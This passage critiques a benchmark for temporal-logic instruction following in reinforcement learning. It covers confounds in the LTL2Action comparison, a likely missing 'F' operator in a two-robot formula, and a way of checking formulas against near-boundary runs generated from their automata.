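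Every method used the same small network and the same amount of training. A method that has to learn the meaning of the logical operators might need a larger network or more practice than one that receives a single subgoal. LTL2Action may therefore have collapsed on long formulas because of its design or because it had not finished learning, and we could distinguish these explanations only by testing it with several network sizes and amounts of training. Guo and colleagues leave robots that follow instructions in ordinary language to other benchmarks, such as CALVIN and LIBERO, so their results don't provide evidence about agents built on large vision-language models.

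The formula itself may also be wrong. The endless response tasks for two robots include requirements such as G(m₀ → F g₁), which means that whenever robot 0 is in magenta, robot 1 must visit green then or later. But one requirement is printed as G(y₁ → g₀), without the F, so robot 0 must be in green at every moment that robot 1 is in yellow. The omission is probably accidental, because the corresponding parts of the other two formulas have the F. If the test program used the printed version, two robots that behaved as the designers intended would break the formula as soon as robot 1 entered yellow while robot 0 was outside green, and an exact check would count this as the agents' failure.

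A tester can catch some of these mistakes before training by using a formula's automaton to generate short runs that only just satisfy the formula and others that only just break it. Someone who knows what the task is for can then judge whether each run should pass, without seeing whether the formula accepts it. In one such run for the formula above, robot 1 enters yellow two steps before robot 0 reaches green. The formula rejects this run, so if the designer accepts it, the formula doesn't match what the designer intended.
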